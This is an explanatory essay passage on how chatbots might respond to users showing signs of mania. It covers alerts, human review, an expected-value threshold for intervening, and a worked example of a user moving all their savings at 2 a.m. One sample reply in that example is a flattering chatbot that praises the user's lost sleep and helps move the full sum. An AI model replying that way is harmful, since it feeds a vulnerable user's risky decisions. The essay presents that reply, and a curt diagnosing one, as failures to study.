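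A chatbot's suggestion to seek help should be as urgent as the signs warrant. NICE tells family doctors to refer people urgently to a specialist if they suspect mania, so "you might consider talking to someone at some point" is too weak when the signs are clear. NICE also tells family doctors not to use questionnaires to identify bipolar disorder in adults, which is a reason for a chatbot not to offer one and report the score.

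**Slowing or pausing the session.** A chatbot can slow the conversation by writing shorter replies and no longer ending them with offers of more work. Break reminders and the sleep nudges that Olisaeloka and colleagues propose are plausible, but no trial described so far has tested them in manic users. Locking someone out is riskier. HealthLink BC notes that manic people often feel isolated and recommends spending time with them, even briefly. A user locked out at 3 a.m. may also open another company's chatbot instead of going to bed.

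ChatGPT can already **alert a contact the user has chosen**, but only talk of suicide or self-harm triggers this. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT must tell the user that it may notify their contact before a reviewer sees the conversation or an alert goes out. The sample alert includes a warning that the system may not reflect what the person is feeling. Each user can have only one contact and can remove that person at any time, so a manic user could do so during an episode.

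If OpenAI extended alerts to mania, users could write an advance plan that sets the trigger, such as three nights of little sleep. A friend who has agreed to receive these alerts will expect some false alarms, so one would do less harm than a surprise call to a parent.

**Human review** can stop a mistaken alert before it reaches the user's friend, which is why OpenAI puts this step first. But reviewers read the same typed words as the model and can't see whether the user has slept. When the concern is mania, they might do better to have the chatbot ask another question than to guess.

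**Calling emergency services** makes sense when someone is about to get hurt, such as a user on a roof who believes they can fly. It is hard to justify for a risky investment. The company may not know where the user is, and a police visit can frighten or endanger a person even if they really are ill. OpenAI says ChatGPT encourages users to contact emergency services when appropriate, which leaves it to the user to make the call.

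### How sure a chatbot should be before it acts

A simple calculation shows why a weak signal can justify some of these responses but not others. Let p be the probability that the user is ill, B the benefit of a response if they are, and C its cost if they are not. On average, responding gains pB and loses (1 − p)C. It is better than doing nothing when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

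p > C / (B + C)

If a question about sleep does 20 times as much good for an ill user as harm to a healthy one, it is worth asking when the probability that the user is ill exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. That threshold rises to 50% for a call to a relative, if the call would do as much harm to a healthy user as good to an ill one. Flags from the classifier with 99% specificity described earlier are right 6% of the time, which would barely justify the question and fall far short of justifying the call.

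By the same rule, if 1,100 people in a million are manic, asking every user about sleep would be worthwhile only if the benefit to each manic user were about 900 times the harm to each healthy one. Avoiding flattery with everyone is easier to justify because it does healthy users very little harm and may even help them.

B is the benefit of the response, which is usually much smaller than the benefit of stopping the episode. If getting a manic user to a doctor in time is worth 1,000 units, but only one user in 50 acts on the suggestion, B is 20. If a response would make even an ill person worse off, for instance by destroying their trust in the only relative they still talk to, B is negative, and no probability that the user is ill is high enough to justify the response.

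A response should also be better than any milder one available, not just better than doing nothing. Suppose asking a question does 20 units of good if the concern is right and 1 unit of harm if it is wrong, while calling a relative does 100 units of good or 100 of harm. If the concern has a 52% chance of being right, the call is worth 4 units on average and the question about 10. The call becomes the better choice only above about 55%. Even then, the chatbot should usually ask first, because the answer may change the probability.

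Nobody has measured B or C for any of these responses, so the rule can't give a company an exact threshold. To use it, though, the company has to state how much harm it thinks a false alarm does. Supporters of the third view would add that the people harmed by false alarms are mostly not the people who benefit from the responses, and that many of them would never have agreed to accept that harm for others' benefit. These supporters could reasonably set C for alerting a relative much higher than they would if they counted only hurt feelings.

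### A user about to invest everything

Suppose a user writes at 2 a.m. after sleeping three hours a night for four nights. They have worked out a trading method that would have made money every day for six weeks, and they want help moving their entire savings of $60,000 into a trading account before the market opens.

Both details fit mania. Holmes writes in *Imagery-Based Cognitive Therapy for Bipolar Disorder and Mood Instability* that people in a manic episode often report sleeping less than four hours a night without feeling tired. *Positive beliefs about mania held by individuals with bipolar disorder* links mania to gambling, excessive spending and poor financial decisions. But healthy people also lose sleep and fall for bad trading methods.

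A flattering chatbot might write:

> This is extraordinary. Most traders spend years looking for an edge like this, and you found it in four nights! When you're this focused, sleep can wait. Let's get the full amount moved before the market opens, and then I'll help you write a pitch for investors.

A diagnosing chatbot might write:

> You are having a manic episode. Your trading method is a grandiose delusion caused by your illness, and I can't discuss it further. Contact a psychiatrist or go to the nearest emergency department.

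A grounded chatbot might write:

> Do you feel tired or fine on three hours of sleep a night? I'd worry about anyone moving all their savings on that little sleep, even with a good idea. Six weeks of past prices isn't enough to tell whether the method works, and you could lose most of the money. I'd suggest leaving it where it is until Thursday and showing the plan to two people you trust. If you're sleeping this little and don't feel tired, I'd urge you to call a doctor in the morning. Doctors take that seriously, and it's often treatable. I can help you test the method on older prices tomorrow.

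The flattering reply treats the lost sleep as part of the achievement and suggests a new project. It would also be a bad reply to a healthy user, because six good weeks are weak evidence of how things will go in the future.

The diagnosing reply may be correct about mania, but the chatbot has too little evidence to know. If the user has a newborn baby and is easily swayed by trading videos, the reply is wrong and insulting. A manic user may take offense too, as many of the students did at a similar explanation. The reply also leaves out why the method might fail, so a user who rejects the diagnosis gets no reason to keep their money in the bank.

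The grounded reply expresses concern about facts the user supplied and questions the method without calling it a delusion. It applies the 48-hour rule and gives a reason to see a doctor without naming an illness. It puts off testing the method because working on it now would keep the user awake. Under Reese and colleagues' criteria, the reply might lose points for questioning a possible delusion and for giving advice. Losing those points seems acceptable when the user could be well and is about to risk everything they have.

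The user's answer about tiredness could change the estimated chance of mania considerably. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance is 5% before the answer, and that 80% of manic people in this position would feel rested, compared with 8% of everyone else. The chance then rises to about 34% if the user feels rested and falls to about 1% if they feel exhausted. At 34%, the chatbot should urge the user more firmly to see a doctor that day and offer to help draft a message to someone they trust. That is still below the 50% threshold for calling a relative without permission.

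If the user dismisses all this and asks for the transfer steps again, refusing would probably achieve little. The bank's website has the same steps, and a user who feels insulted may look for a more agreeable chatbot. A chatbot could give the steps, repeat once that the whole sum is at risk, and suggest starting with an amount the user can afford to lose. If the user had written an advance plan like the teacher's, with a $500 limit, the chatbot should keep to the limit and offer to text her sister.
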